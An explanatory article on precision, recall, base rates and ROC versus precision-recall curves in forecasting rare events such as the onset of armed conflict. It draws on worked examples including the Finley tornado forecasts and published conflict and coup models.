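# Precision and recall in forecasting rare events such as the onset of armed conflict

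## What precision and recall measure in a yes-or-no forecast

Precision and recall measure how well a set of yes-or-no forecasts turned out. Precision is the share of "yes" forecasts that came true. Recall is the share of actual events that the forecaster had predicted. Both terms come from research on document search, where precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search retrieved. Doctors and weather forecasters use the same two quantities under other names.

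Precision and recall matter most when the event is rare. In any given year, nearly every country at peace stays at peace. A forecaster can err by predicting wars that don't happen, which lowers precision, or by missing the few that do, which lowers recall. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

### From a risk score to a warning

Conflict forecasters first choose a unit of analysis, the place and period that receives one forecast and one outcome. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026) explain in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction* that most systems forecast by year or by month, for either whole countries or small squares on a map grid. A statistical model fitted to past data (earlier violence, population, the economy, sometimes news reports) then gives each unit a risk score, usually a probability rather than a yes or no.

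In *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics*, Mueller, Rauh and Seimon (2024) describe conflictforecast.org, a public forecasting system that they update every month. It gives risks for the next 3 and the next 12 months for more than 170 countries, and also covers about 65,000 grid squares of roughly 55 by 55 kilometres. Another public system, *VIEWS*, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, gives the probability that deaths in a country or grid square will pass set levels, up to 36 months ahead.

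The user turns risk scores into warnings by picking a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a country with a 12% risk gets a warning and a country with an 8% risk does not. A different threshold can produce different warnings from the same scores. The forecaster then compares each warning with the outcome, after waiting to see what happens or, in a test on past data, looking it up.

### When a conflict counts as having begun

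Recording the outcome also takes a rule, and the choice of rule affects the score. The best-known rule comes from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines a state-based armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which two parties, at least one of them the government of a state, use armed force and cause at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. Coders apply the 25-death minimum to each pair of opponents separately, so if a government fights two rebel groups and each fight kills 20 people in a year, they record no conflict for that year.

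Deaths are also counted by calendar year, so thirty deaths between June and September make a conflict year, but the same number between November and February may leave both years under the threshold of 25. In Eritrea, then part of Ethiopia, the first battle deaths came in September 1961, but the fighting did not reach 25 deaths in a year until three years later. A forecast of that war for 1961 would therefore count as a false alarm.

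Onset is the first period of conflict after a period of peace. A war that runs for ten years without a break has one onset and nine years of continuation. Researchers separate the two because continuation is easy to forecast from the previous year's conflict. They also have to decide how much peace must come before an onset. *UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) offers versions in which a restarted conflict counts as a new onset after 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 quiet years. In the country-level data, a country that already has a civil conflict is not at risk of another onset, but in the conflict-level data it is, and one country can have several onsets in the same year.

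*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) uses a much looser rule, counting a country-month as conflict if it has at least one fatality related to armed conflict. It keeps the month in which violence starts and sets the later months of the same episode to missing, so that forecasting a war already under way doesn't count as a success. This gives 2,112 onsets in about 56,000 country-months, or 3.8%. Almost 90% of these onsets come within two years of the previous violence. In countries more than ten years past their last conflict, the cases Mueller and Rauh call the hard problem, conflict begins in only about 0.2% of months.

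Mueller and colleagues also forecast a stricter outcome on their site, 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. That is 25 deaths in a country of 50 million people and two in a country of 4 million. A precision of 15% under one of these definitions does not show the same forecasting skill as 15% under another.

### Four outcomes and five measures

Suppose a researcher follows 150 countries for ten years, for a total of 1,500 country-years, and that, for simplicity, an onset is possible in every one. Onsets occur in 30 country-years, or 2%. A model issues 100 warnings, and 15 are correct.

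| | Onset | No onset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 15 true positives | 85 false positives | 100 |
| No warning | 15 false negatives | 1,385 true negatives | 1,400 |
| Total | 30 | 1,470 | 1,500 |

Every unit falls into one of the four inner cells. Forecasters of physical events have plainer names for these cells. The Space Weather Prediction Center, a US government office that forecasts solar storms, calls them hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections.

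The warning row has 15 hits among 100 warnings, so precision is 15%. The onset column has the same 15 hits among 30 onsets, so recall is 50%. Precision estimates the probability of an onset given a warning, and recall estimates the probability of a warning given an onset. People easily confuse these probabilities, which can be very far apart when events are rare.

Three more quantities come from the same table. The false positive rate is the share of non-events that received a warning, here 85 out of 1,470, or 5.8%. The base rate is the share of all units in which the event occurs, here 2%. Lift is precision divided by the base rate. Placing 100 warnings at random over these country-years would yield two hits on average, while the model has 15, a lift of 7.5. Equivalently, the warnings cover 6.7% of the country-years and contain 50% of the onsets, 7.5 times the share expected at random.

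The formulas and their other names are below. TP, FP, FN and TN stand for true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives.

| Measure | Formula | Example | In medicine | In weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 15% | Positive predictive value | Success ratio, fraction of hits |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 50% | Sensitivity | Probability of detection, hit rate |
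| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5.8% | 1 minus specificity | False alarm rate, probability of false detection |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all units | 2% | Prevalence | Base rate, climatology |
| Lift | Precision / base rate | 7.5 | No usual name | No usual name |

UCAR (2018), from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research in the United States, lists two weather forecasting measures with similar names, the false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were wrong, or one minus precision, and in the example it is 85%. The false alarm rate is the false positive rate, 5.8%. Both are based on the same 85 mistakes, divided by different totals, so "false alarms: 6%" in a report on a warning system is ambiguous unless the report gives the denominator.

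Precision and recall both leave out the 1,385 true negatives, so a forecaster gets no credit for correctly predicting no war in Denmark. This is an advantage when events are rare, because nearly all of those country-years were never in doubt.

### Why the share of correct forecasts misleads

Accuracy, the most obvious measure of a forecaster, is the share of all forecasts that are correct, or (TP + TN) divided by all units. The model in the example was right in 1,400 cases out of 1,500, which is 93.3%. A forecaster who never warns of anything is right in 1,470 cases, which is 98%, but misses all 30 events.

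Compared with never issuing a warning, each hit adds one correct forecast and each false alarm removes one, so the model gains 15 and loses 85. Warnings therefore improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. That is a very high bar when 2% of cases are positive. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed war as equal errors, so a government that would gladly look into six quiet countries to catch one coming war has no reason to adopt that standard.

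Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox. A model with lower accuracy may have greater predictive power than one with higher accuracy, as Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014) note in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*. Critics first noticed the problem in tornado forecasts. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, mostly for periods of eight hours, stating whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996) reconstructs the results in *The Finley Affair*. Finley made 2,803 forecasts, 100 of them for tornadoes. Tornadoes followed 28 of those but not the other 72. Another 23 tornadoes came without a warning, and the remaining 2,680 forecasts correctly predicted no tornado.

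That is an accuracy of 96.6%, and Finley published percentages of this kind. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert was criticizing the measure, and Finley's forecasts did have value, with a precision of 28% and a recall of 55%. Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of the cases, so the lift was a little over 15, and 100 random warnings would have produced about two hits instead of 28.

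Gilbert and two other critics each proposed a replacement within months. Gilbert left out the correct forecasts of no tornado and divided the hits by all cases in which a tornado was forecast or observed, which gave 0.23, or 0.22 after a correction for lucky hits. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed what is now called recall minus the false positive rate and got 0.52. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle multiplied precision by recall, also corrected for luck, and got 0.14. All three used the same table of 2,803 forecasts, and Murphy notes that their measures are still widely used, mostly under later names.

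The paradox is more extreme in political forecasting. Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014), in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, built a model to forecast coups, revolts and other irregular removals of leaders. Their data contain 44 such events in 25,748 country-months, so a forecast of "no" every time is 99.8% accurate. At one threshold their model issued 81 warnings, of which 4 were right, and its accuracy was 99.5%. At a lower threshold it caught 22 of the 44 events but raised 2,199 false alarms, and its accuracy fell to 91.4%. (Beger and colleagues print 98.8%, but the counts in their table give the lower figure.) Always forecasting "no" is the most accurate of the three options, even though it finds no events. Part of the difficulty comes from counting by month, which makes events a smaller share of the cases.

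### Why one number without the other means little

Replacing accuracy with precision alone, or with recall alone, does not solve the problem, because each is easy to push to 100%.

A forecaster who warns about every country in every year of the example issues 1,500 warnings and catches all 30 onsets. Recall is 100%, but precision is only 2%, the same as the base rate, and lift is 1, no better than guessing. A forecaster can get perfect precision almost as easily by waiting for a country where rebels are already massing outside the capital and issuing one correct warning in ten years. Precision is then 100% and lift is 50, but recall is 3.3%, because 29 of the 30 onsets had no warning. For a forecaster who never warns, recall is zero and precision is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Real systems fall between these extremes, and changing the threshold moves them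 towards one or the other.

A single lucky warning can give a model perfect precision, and this has happened in published results. Beger and colleagues built their forecast from seven smaller models and reported the scores of each. In the test period, which had eight irregular leadership changes, the model they label "global instability" had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12.5%, which means it issued one correct warning and missed the other seven events. On the data used to fit it, at a lower threshold, the same model had a precision of 0.8%.

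## How the threshold and the base rate set precision and recall

Lowering the threshold catches more events but usually reduces precision. The base rate also affects precision, sometimes drastically, but not recall. One formula covers both effects.

### Precision from three rates

Let π stand for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, and suppose there are N units. Then πN of them are events, and the model catches a share r of these, which makes πrN hits. The other (1 − π)N units are non-events, and the model raises a false alarm on a share f of them, which makes (1 − π)fN false alarms. Precision is hits divided by all warnings, and N cancels:

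precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

In the example of 1,500 country-years, the base rate π is 0.02, recall r is 0.5 and the false-positive rate f is 0.0578. The numerator is πr, or 0.0100, and the false-alarm term is 0.98 × 0.0578, or 0.0567. Precision is therefore 0.0100 / 0.0667, or 15%, which matches the direct count of warnings.

The formula is a case of Bayes' theorem, which turns the probability of a warning given an onset into the probability of an onset given a warning. Sameni (2025) derives it that way in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in the textbook chapter *Evaluation*, gives the same equation for document search, using "generality" for the base rate and "fallout" for the false positive rate.

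The formula is easier to use in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 2% base rate means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Dividing the hits by the false alarms gives:

odds that a warning is right = π/(1 − π) × r/f

The odds that a warning is correct equal the base-rate odds multiplied by r/f, where r is recall, the share of onsets that the model warns about, and f is the share of non-events for which it warns. With a base rate of 2%, the base-rate odds are 1/49. If r is 0.5 and f is 0.0578, r/f is 8.65, so the odds after a warning are 0.176, or about 15 to 85, which is a precision of 15%. A warning from this model multiplies the odds of an onset by 8.65 whatever the base rate. If r and f were equal, a warning would leave the odds unchanged.

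### The same model at different base rates

Recall is a share of the events and the false positive rate is a share of the non-events, so neither changes when events become rarer relative to non-events. Precision depends on both groups, so it falls. The table keeps the example's recall of 50% and false positive rate of 5.8% and varies only the base rate. The base rates of 40%, 0.5% and 0.2% are the monthly risks of a new onset that Mueller and Rauh find in countries with different lengths of time since their last violence.

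| Base rate | Where such a rate occurs | Precision | Warnings per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Test sample with equal numbers of events and non-events | 90% | 1.1 |
| 40% | Countries where fighting has just stopped | 85% | 1.2 |
| 2% | The example | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.5% | Countries more than two years past conflict | 4.2% | 24 |
| 0.2% | Countries more than ten years past conflict | 1.7% | 59 |

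The table holds recall and the false positive rate constant across these groups to show the effect of the base rate, which is enough by itself to change a warning from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. A real model's recall and false positive rate would vary across the groups, because it relies heavily on recent violence to tell countries apart.

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, checked the formula on simulated data. Williams trained a simple classifier, measured its precision at every level of recall on a test set of 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, and used the formula to predict its precision with one positive for every ten negatives. A second test set, with 500 positives and 5,000 negatives, gave a curve very close to the prediction. Readers can correct published results in the same way. If a conflict model has 90% precision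 on a sample with as many onsets as quiet periods, the table's first and third rows show that its precision might be 15% in practice.

When precision is already low, halving the base rate roughly halves precision. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), who work on events such as cardiac arrest in hospital, point out in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* that precision approaches zero as events get rarer unless the false positive rate is extremely small. Even a very small false positive rate only delays the fall. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) plots precision against the base rate for a hypothetical classifier with 60% recall and a false positive rate of one in a thousand. The formula gives this classifier a precision of 92% at a 2% base rate, 55% at 0.2% and 6% at 0.01%.

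### What happens when the threshold drops

Sameni observes that once a model is trained and the test data are fixed, the threshold is the only thing left to adjust. Each threshold gives one pair of precision and recall values. The precision-recall curve plots these pairs, with recall on the horizontal axis and precision on the vertical axis.

Lowering the threshold keeps every existing warning and adds new ones. The number of events doesn't change, so recall, the share of events that had a warning, rises if any of the new warnings are hits and otherwise stays the same. Precision, the share of warnings that are hits, rises if the new warnings have a higher share of hits than the old ones and falls if they have a lower share.

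Buckland and Gey (1994), in *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, worked out exactly when a document search can avoid the trade-off. Retrieving more documents avoids it only if the new batch contains at least as large a share of relevant documents as everything retrieved so far. A good search system puts its best matches first, so it will rarely meet that condition. Even a perfect system eventually fails to meet it, as in their illustration, where 100 of 1,000 documents are relevant and the system retrieves those 100 first. Its precision stays at 100% until it has found them all, then falls towards 10% as it retrieves the rest.

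Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events follow in about a tenth of the cases given a 10% risk. With calibrated forecasts, a forecaster can calculate the expected precision in advance by averaging the stated risks of the flagged cases. If the forecaster warns about three countries with risks of 40%, 30% and 20%, the expected precision is 30%. Lowering the threshold to include a country at 10% reduces it to 25%. Every case added by a lower threshold has a lower risk than the cases already flagged, so the average must fall.

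For this argument, it is enough that a higher score always goes with a higher chance of the event, even if the scores are not calibrated. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that this condition holds exactly when the ROC curve is concave. The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate over all thresholds, and it is concave if it never gets steeper as the false positive rate rises. The ratio r/f is the slope of a straight line from the corner of the plot, where both rates are zero, to the point for a given threshold. On a concave curve, that line gets flatter as the threshold falls. So r/f falls, and by the odds formula, precision falls too.

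Lowering the threshold can sharply reduce precision in real data. When Beger and colleagues did this with their model of irregular leadership changes, precision fell from 4.9% to 1.0%, because only 18 of the 2,140 extra warnings were correct.

Calibration also affects how to interpret a false alarm. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a study that forecasts conflict in map-grid cells, reports several false positives in northeastern Nigeria after the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015. It argues that the risk there never went away and that sending resources to such places may not have been a waste. That may be right, but one region is too little evidence to tell. A researcher can test the forecasts' calibration by counting how often violence followed similar warnings elsewhere. If the forecasts were calibrated, that share should be close to the probability they gave.

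The same study uses a threshold of 6%, chosen by convention so that the number of predicted conflicts roughly matches the number observed in the last month of training data. A forecaster who issues as many warnings as there are events gets equal precision and recall, because recall divided by precision equals the number of warnings divided by the number of events. Issuing more warnings than events makes recall higher than precision, and issuing fewer makes it lower. In the 1,500 country-year example, there are 100 warnings and 30 onsets, so recall (50%) is 3.3 times precision (15%).

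### Why real curves are jagged

The argument from calibration describes what to expect on average, but in any actual list, some cases have events while some with higher risks don't. The ten countries in the table below have calibrated risks that add up to three expected events, and three of them, B, C and G, have an event. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold just low enough to include that country.

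| Country | Stated risk | Event? | Recall | Expected precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | No | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 55% | Yes | 33% | 58% | 50% |
| C | 50% | Yes | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| D | 40% | No | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| E | 30% | No | 67% | 47% | 40% |
| F | 25% | No | 67% | 43% | 33% |
| G | 15% | Yes | 100% | 39% | 43% |
| H | 11% | No | 100% | 36% | 38% |
| I | 9% | No | 100% | 33% | 33% |
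| J | 5% | No | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Expected precision declines smoothly from 60% to 30%. Actual precision starts at zero, climbs to 67%, falls to 33%, jumps to 43% at country G and then declines again. A new warning that turns out to be an event raises both recall and precision (unless precision is already 100%), while a false alarm lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, part of an online textbook on document search, calls the resulting shape a saw-tooth. In the last row every country has a warning, so precision equals the base rate, here 30%.

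A precision-recall curve has large jumps in precision where there are few warnings. One different outcome changes precision by 33 percentage points when there are three warnings, but by only one point when there are 100. The left end of the curve, where the threshold is highest, is therefore the least reliable part, and for rare events it is often the part that users care about.

Researchers sometimes smooth out the jagged precision-recall curve. The usual method, as Stanford NLP explains it, replaces the precision at each level of recall with the best precision found at that level or any higher one. Country B's 50% becomes 67%, the precision one country further down the list. The reasoning is that anyone would look at a few more cases if that raised precision. Someone reading search results one by one can do this, but a conflict forecaster can't, because the outcomes that show where to stop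 aren't known until months later. Smoothed curves from small samples are therefore likely to look a little better than the warnings a user would have received.

ROC curves are jagged for the same reason. Gneiting and Vogel note that curves computed from samples are usually not concave, and that statisticians can repair them by merging neighbouring cases that are out of order and using each merged group's observed share of events as its risk. In the table, A, B and C would merge into one group with a risk of 67%. This calibrates the forecasts to the data at hand, but a chance pattern among ten countries may not hold in the next ten.

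### A model with a ROC AUC of 0.90

To see how steep the trade-off is for a good model, suppose the scores of non-events follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of events follow one with the same standard deviation and a higher mean, d. The ROC AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, then depends only on d. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) gives the relation as d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. For an AUC of 0.90, Φ⁻¹ is 1.28 and d is 1.81.

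To catch half of the events, the forecaster sets the threshold at 1.81, the middle of the events' bell curve. About 3.5% of non-events score above it. To catch 80%, the forecaster lowers the threshold by 0.84 standard deviations to 0.97, and 16.6% of non-events score above that. Putting these rates into the formula gives the precision at each base rate.

| Recall | Threshold score | False positive rate | Precision at 2% base rate | Precision at 0.2% base rate |
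|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.65 | 0.4% | 51% | 9% |
| 50% | 1.81 | 3.5% | 23% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.97 | 16.6% | 9% | 1% |

An AUC of 0.90 makes a predictor "strong" in the terms that Gneiting and Vogel propose. When such a predictor catches half of the events, more than three in four of its warnings are wrong if the base rate is 2%. If the base rate is 0.2%, as it is for the hard cases in Mueller and Rauh's work, 97 in 100 are wrong.

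Over 1,500 country-years with 30 onsets, the model catches 15 onsets with about 51 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to catch 9 more onsets adds about 190 false alarms. Fewer than one in twenty of the added warnings is correct, though precision across all warnings is still 9%.

The precision of calibrated forecasts is higher than the warning threshold because it averages over all the flagged cases, many of them well above the threshold. In this model, catching half of the onsets at a 2% base rate means warning whenever the calibrated risk is above about 9.5%, which gives a precision of 23%. For 80% recall, the threshold is about 2.2%, barely above the base rate, so the forecaster also warns about countries that are hardly riskier than usual.

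These figures are based on the assumption that scores follow bell curves, which may not be true of conflict scores. The psychologist John Swets used the same curves in the 1960s to compare some fifty document search methods. Van Rijsbergen objected that the model treats scores as continuous, although the search systems in those tests produced only whole numbers, and that nobody had shown the scores of more sophisticated systems to be bell-shaped.

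The figures in the table also depend on the two bell curves being equally wide. Gneiting and Vogel point out that two bell curves give a concave ROC curve only if they have equal width. If events have the narrower curve, the highest scores belong mostly to non-events, and precision falls towards zero as the threshold rises. If events have the wider curve, precision at high thresholds is higher than in the table. With events 1.5 times as spread out as non-events and the AUC still at 0.90, precision at a 2% base rate and 50% recall is 49%, more than twice the figure in the table, while at 80% recall it is 10%, almost unchanged. The table is therefore a fair guide to how fast precision falls as recall rises and events get rarer, but not to the exact precision of a model with a given AUC.

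### How few false alarms a target allows

The formula also runs backwards. A user who needs a certain precision P at a certain recall can solve for the highest false positive rate that allows it:

f = πr(1 − P) / ((1 − π)P)

To reach 50% precision, the false positive rate can be no higher than recall times the base-rate odds. At 50% recall, that limit is 0.5 × 1/49, or about 1%, for a 2% base rate, and 0.5 × 1/499, or about 0.1%, for a 0.2% base rate. The table also gives the limits for lower precision targets, all at 50% recall.

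| Target precision | Highest false positive rate at 2% base rate | Highest false positive rate at 0.2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 25% | 3.1% | 0.30% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 0.90% |

When onsets are rarer, a model needs a lower false alarm rate to keep the same precision and recall. In 1,500 country-years with 30 onsets (a 2% base rate), a model that catches 15 onsets at 50% precision raises 15 false alarms across the 1,470 country-years without an onset. At a 0.2% base rate, 30 onsets are spread over 15,000 country-years. To catch 15 of them at 50% precision, the model can still raise only 15 false alarms, but across 14,970 country-years without an onset.

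The equal-width model with an AUC of 0.90 has a false positive rate of 3.5% at 50% recall. For 50% precision, that rate is about three and a half times too high at a 2% base rate and about 35 times too high at 0.2%. Under the same assumptions, reaching 50% precision at 50% recall would require an AUC of about 0.95 at the 2% base rate and 0.985 at 0.2%.

A low base rate limits precision even when recall is perfect. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives the example of a system that catches every event and has a false positive rate of 1%. If there is one event for every hundred non-events, half of the system's warnings are wrong. Because a ROC curve doesn't include the base rate, readers can't work out precision from the curve alone, so the paper recommends that authors who publish one also state how rare the event is in real use.

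### Moving along a curve and moving to a better one

Changing the threshold trades precision against recall along a single curve, and the best point on that curve depends on how much false alarms and missed events harm the user. The model's skill is the same at every point. Two reports on the same system, one giving 23% precision at 50% recall and the other 9% precision at 80% recall, may therefore reflect the same skill measured at different thresholds.

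Some changes that look like improvements mostly move a model along its curve. Because rare events provide few training examples, developers often rebalance the training data so that events make up a larger share than in reality. The model then gives higher scores and issues more warnings. Williams shows that for a model that estimates probabilities, rebalancing should in principle add the same constant to the log odds of every case. The ranking and the curve then stay the same, and only the effective threshold shifts. In practice the model's estimates may also change somewhat, so developers have to test whether the ranking improved.

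A better curve has higher precision at the same recall. The comparison of the two cases below assumes a 2% base rate and bell curves of equal width.

| Recall | Precision with AUC 0.90 | Precision with AUC 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 80% | 9% | 19% |

Getting from the first column to the second takes information that better separates future events from non-events, or a model that makes better use of existing information. Buckland and Gey describe one way to do this in document search. A reader who wants English-language descriptions of industry in Dresden in the 1930s will probably just type "Dresden", which gives high recall and low precision. A second search, run only on the documents already found, can use details left out of the first, such as language and date, to raise precision without losing recall. Lowering the threshold on the second search still reduces precision,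 so the trade-off remains, but with higher precision for the same recall.

To forecast conflict, Mueller and Rauh add the topics of more than four million newspaper articles to the record of past violence. Their model, a random forest, combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions. The trees tend to sort by past violence first and then by news topics, which can distinguish among countries that have been peaceful for years. Some of the useful topics, such as trade and business, are not about violence and are associated with lower risk. Mueller and Rauh also tried the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by how much of each a country exports. Such prices play a central part in research on the causes of conflict, but they did not forecast outbreaks well.

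Comparing two models is simple when one model's curve lies above the other's everywhere. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on weather forecasts, restates a theorem that, once the curves have been corrected for cases ranked out of order, a forecast that is better everywhere on the ROC curve is also better everywhere on the precision-recall curve, and vice versa. When the curves cross, neither forecast is better for every user. One may have higher precision for a user who can follow up only a few warnings, and the other for a user who wants to miss as few events as possible.

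## Theory and simulation on which summary score to trust

A curve shows the whole trade-off, but a researcher comparing dozens of models usually wants one number for each. The two most common choices are the ROC AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, and they can rank the same models in opposite orders. Two papers from 2024 argue that the long-standing standard advice to use the precision-recall area when events are rare is mistaken.

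### Two curves from the same counts

Each threshold gives one table of four counts, and so one point on each curve. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that the two curves contain the same information for a given dataset. If the numbers of events and non-events are fixed, one point on either curve determines all four counts, except where recall is zero, because precision is then zero however many false alarms there are.

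They also proved the rule from the previous section that a model with the higher curve everywhere on the ROC plot also has the higher curve everywhere on the precision-recall plot. Because the number of events is fixed, both models have the same number of hits at any given level of recall. The model with the higher ROC curve has a lower false positive rate at that recall, so it has fewer false alarms and therefore higher precision. The argument also works in reverse.

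The choice between the two areas therefore matters only when the curves cross, and then it can matter a great deal. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 events and 2,000 non-events. Model II has the higher ROC AUC, 0.875 against 0.813, but Model I has a much larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.514 against 0.038. Model I puts over half of the events at the top of its list and ranks the others badly. Model II's scores are what a model would get by spreading the 20 events evenly among the 500 highest-ranked non-events. Such a model never ranks an event very low, but at every threshold it produces 25 false alarms per hit, a precision of 3.8%.

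### Average precision and its no-skill level

Average precision is the usual way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve. The researcher goes down the ranked list, notes the precision each time an event appears, and averages those values. In the previous section's list of ten countries, the events ranked second, third and seventh, where precision was 50%, 67% and 43%, so average precision is 0.53. The ROC AUC of the same list is 0.71, because the event ranks above the non-event in 15 of the 21 possible pairs.

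A model with no skill has a ROC AUC of 0.5 whatever the base rate. Its average precision is about equal to the base rate, because a random selection of cases contains events in their usual proportion (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). An average precision of 0.10 is therefore poor if half of the cases are events, but five times the no-skill level if 2% are.

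The base rate is a slightly low benchmark in small samples, because a random ordering sometimes puts an event first, which gives 100% precision at that point. For 30 events in 1,500 cases, random orderings average 0.025, compared with a base rate of 0.020. For three events in ten cases they average 0.45, compared with 0.30, which makes the 0.53 above much less impressive.

Some software joins the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines and measures the area underneath. Davis and Goadrich show that this can inflate the score. Suppose one threshold gives 5 hits and 5 false alarms, and a lower one gives 10 hits and 30 false alarms. In between, each extra hit comes with five extra false alarms, so at 7 hits precision is 7 out of 22, or 32%. A straight line would put it at 40%. In their most extreme case, a curve drawn from a single point had an area of 0.50 with straight lines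 and 0.031 when calculated correctly. A reader comparing published areas should check which method each study used.

### Why average precision does not carry over between datasets

Some combinations of precision and recall are impossible. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, give the example of 100 events and 200 non-events. A model can have 20% recall and 20% precision, with 20 hits and 80 false alarms. It cannot have 60% recall and 20% precision, because that would take 240 false alarms and there are only 200 non-events. The worst possible model raises a false alarm on every non-event before it finds any event, so for base rate π and recall r:

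lowest possible precision = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

Setting the false positive rate to 1 in the precision formula gives the lowest possible precision-recall curve. The area under it, which is the minimum score for any model, is 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π, where π is the share of cases that are events. This minimum is 0.31 when half of the cases are events, but only about 0.01 when 2% are. For rare events it is roughly half the base rate, too small to matter by itself. It matters when a researcher discards non-events to balance a test set, because the score then rises even if the model is unchanged.

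The free area accounts for only a small part of the rise. Boyd and colleagues trained a model to predict which professor advises which student, using data with equal numbers of true and false pairs. Its precision-recall area was 0.851 on a similarly balanced test set and 0.330 on the original data, where 4% of pairs were true. Boyd and colleagues propose a normalised score that subtracts the free area and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. The normalised scores are 0.785 and 0.316, so the gap narrows only a little.

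The table shows the same effect for the model with equal-width bell curves and a ROC AUC of 0.90.

| Base rate | ROC AUC | No-skill average precision | Model's average precision | Ratio to no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 2% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 |
| 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.07 | 33 |

Dividing average precision by its no-skill level does not make scores comparable across base rates, because the ratio rises as events get rarer. Subtracting the no-skill level does not work either. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested both corrections by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. For three classifiers of different skill, they drew 10,000 cases with one event for every 1, 9 or 99 non-events, and repeated each draw 1,000 times. Each classifier's ROC AUC stayed the same at all three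 ratios. The area under the precision-recall curve changed greatly, and subtracting, dividing or rescaling by the base rate did not remove the change, because its size depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. Average precision therefore cannot be used to compare two conflict models tested on data with different base rates, such as country-years and country-months.

### The case for the precision-recall area

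Saito and Rehmsmeier, who work in bioinformatics, simulated classifiers at five levels of skill, from random to perfect. They ran 1,000 rounds, each with 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. Two of the classifiers had a ROC AUC of 0.8. One was good at "early retrieval", meaning it put many positives at the very top of its ranking. The other was weak at the top but rarely gave a positive a very low score. The precision of each with 10,000 negatives can be calculated from the score distributions used in the simulation.

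| Recall | Precision of the classifier that is good at the top | Precision of the classifier that is weak at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 24% |
| 90% | 12% | 17% |

The curves cross at a recall of a little over 70%. A user who can follow up only a few warnings would want the classifier that is more accurate among its highest-ranked cases. The ROC AUC does not reflect this difference, but the precision-recall area is higher for that classifier.

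Their second argument is about how people read the ROC plot. At 50% recall, the weaker classifier has a false positive rate of 16%, which looks respectable on the plot at any base rate. That rate means 160 false alarms for 500 hits when there are 1,000 negatives, but 1,600 false alarms for the same 500 hits when there are 10,000.

They then re-tested five programs that search genomes for the genes of very small RNA molecules. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, a base rate of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the highest ROC AUC (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the largest area under the precision-recall curve (0.106, against 0.054 for RNAmicro).

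Cranmer and Desmarais (2016) make the same case for war between states in *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* Their data cover pairs of countries in each year from 1979 to 2001, with a separate entry for each possible attacker. Well under 1% of these entries contain the start of a conflict. Their best model had a precision-recall area of just over 0.07 but a ROC AUC of around 0.90. Which information was most useful also depended on the score. Models that used only the past network of conflicts did best by precision-recall area, while models that used standard variables such as trade, distance and democracy did better by ROC AUC.

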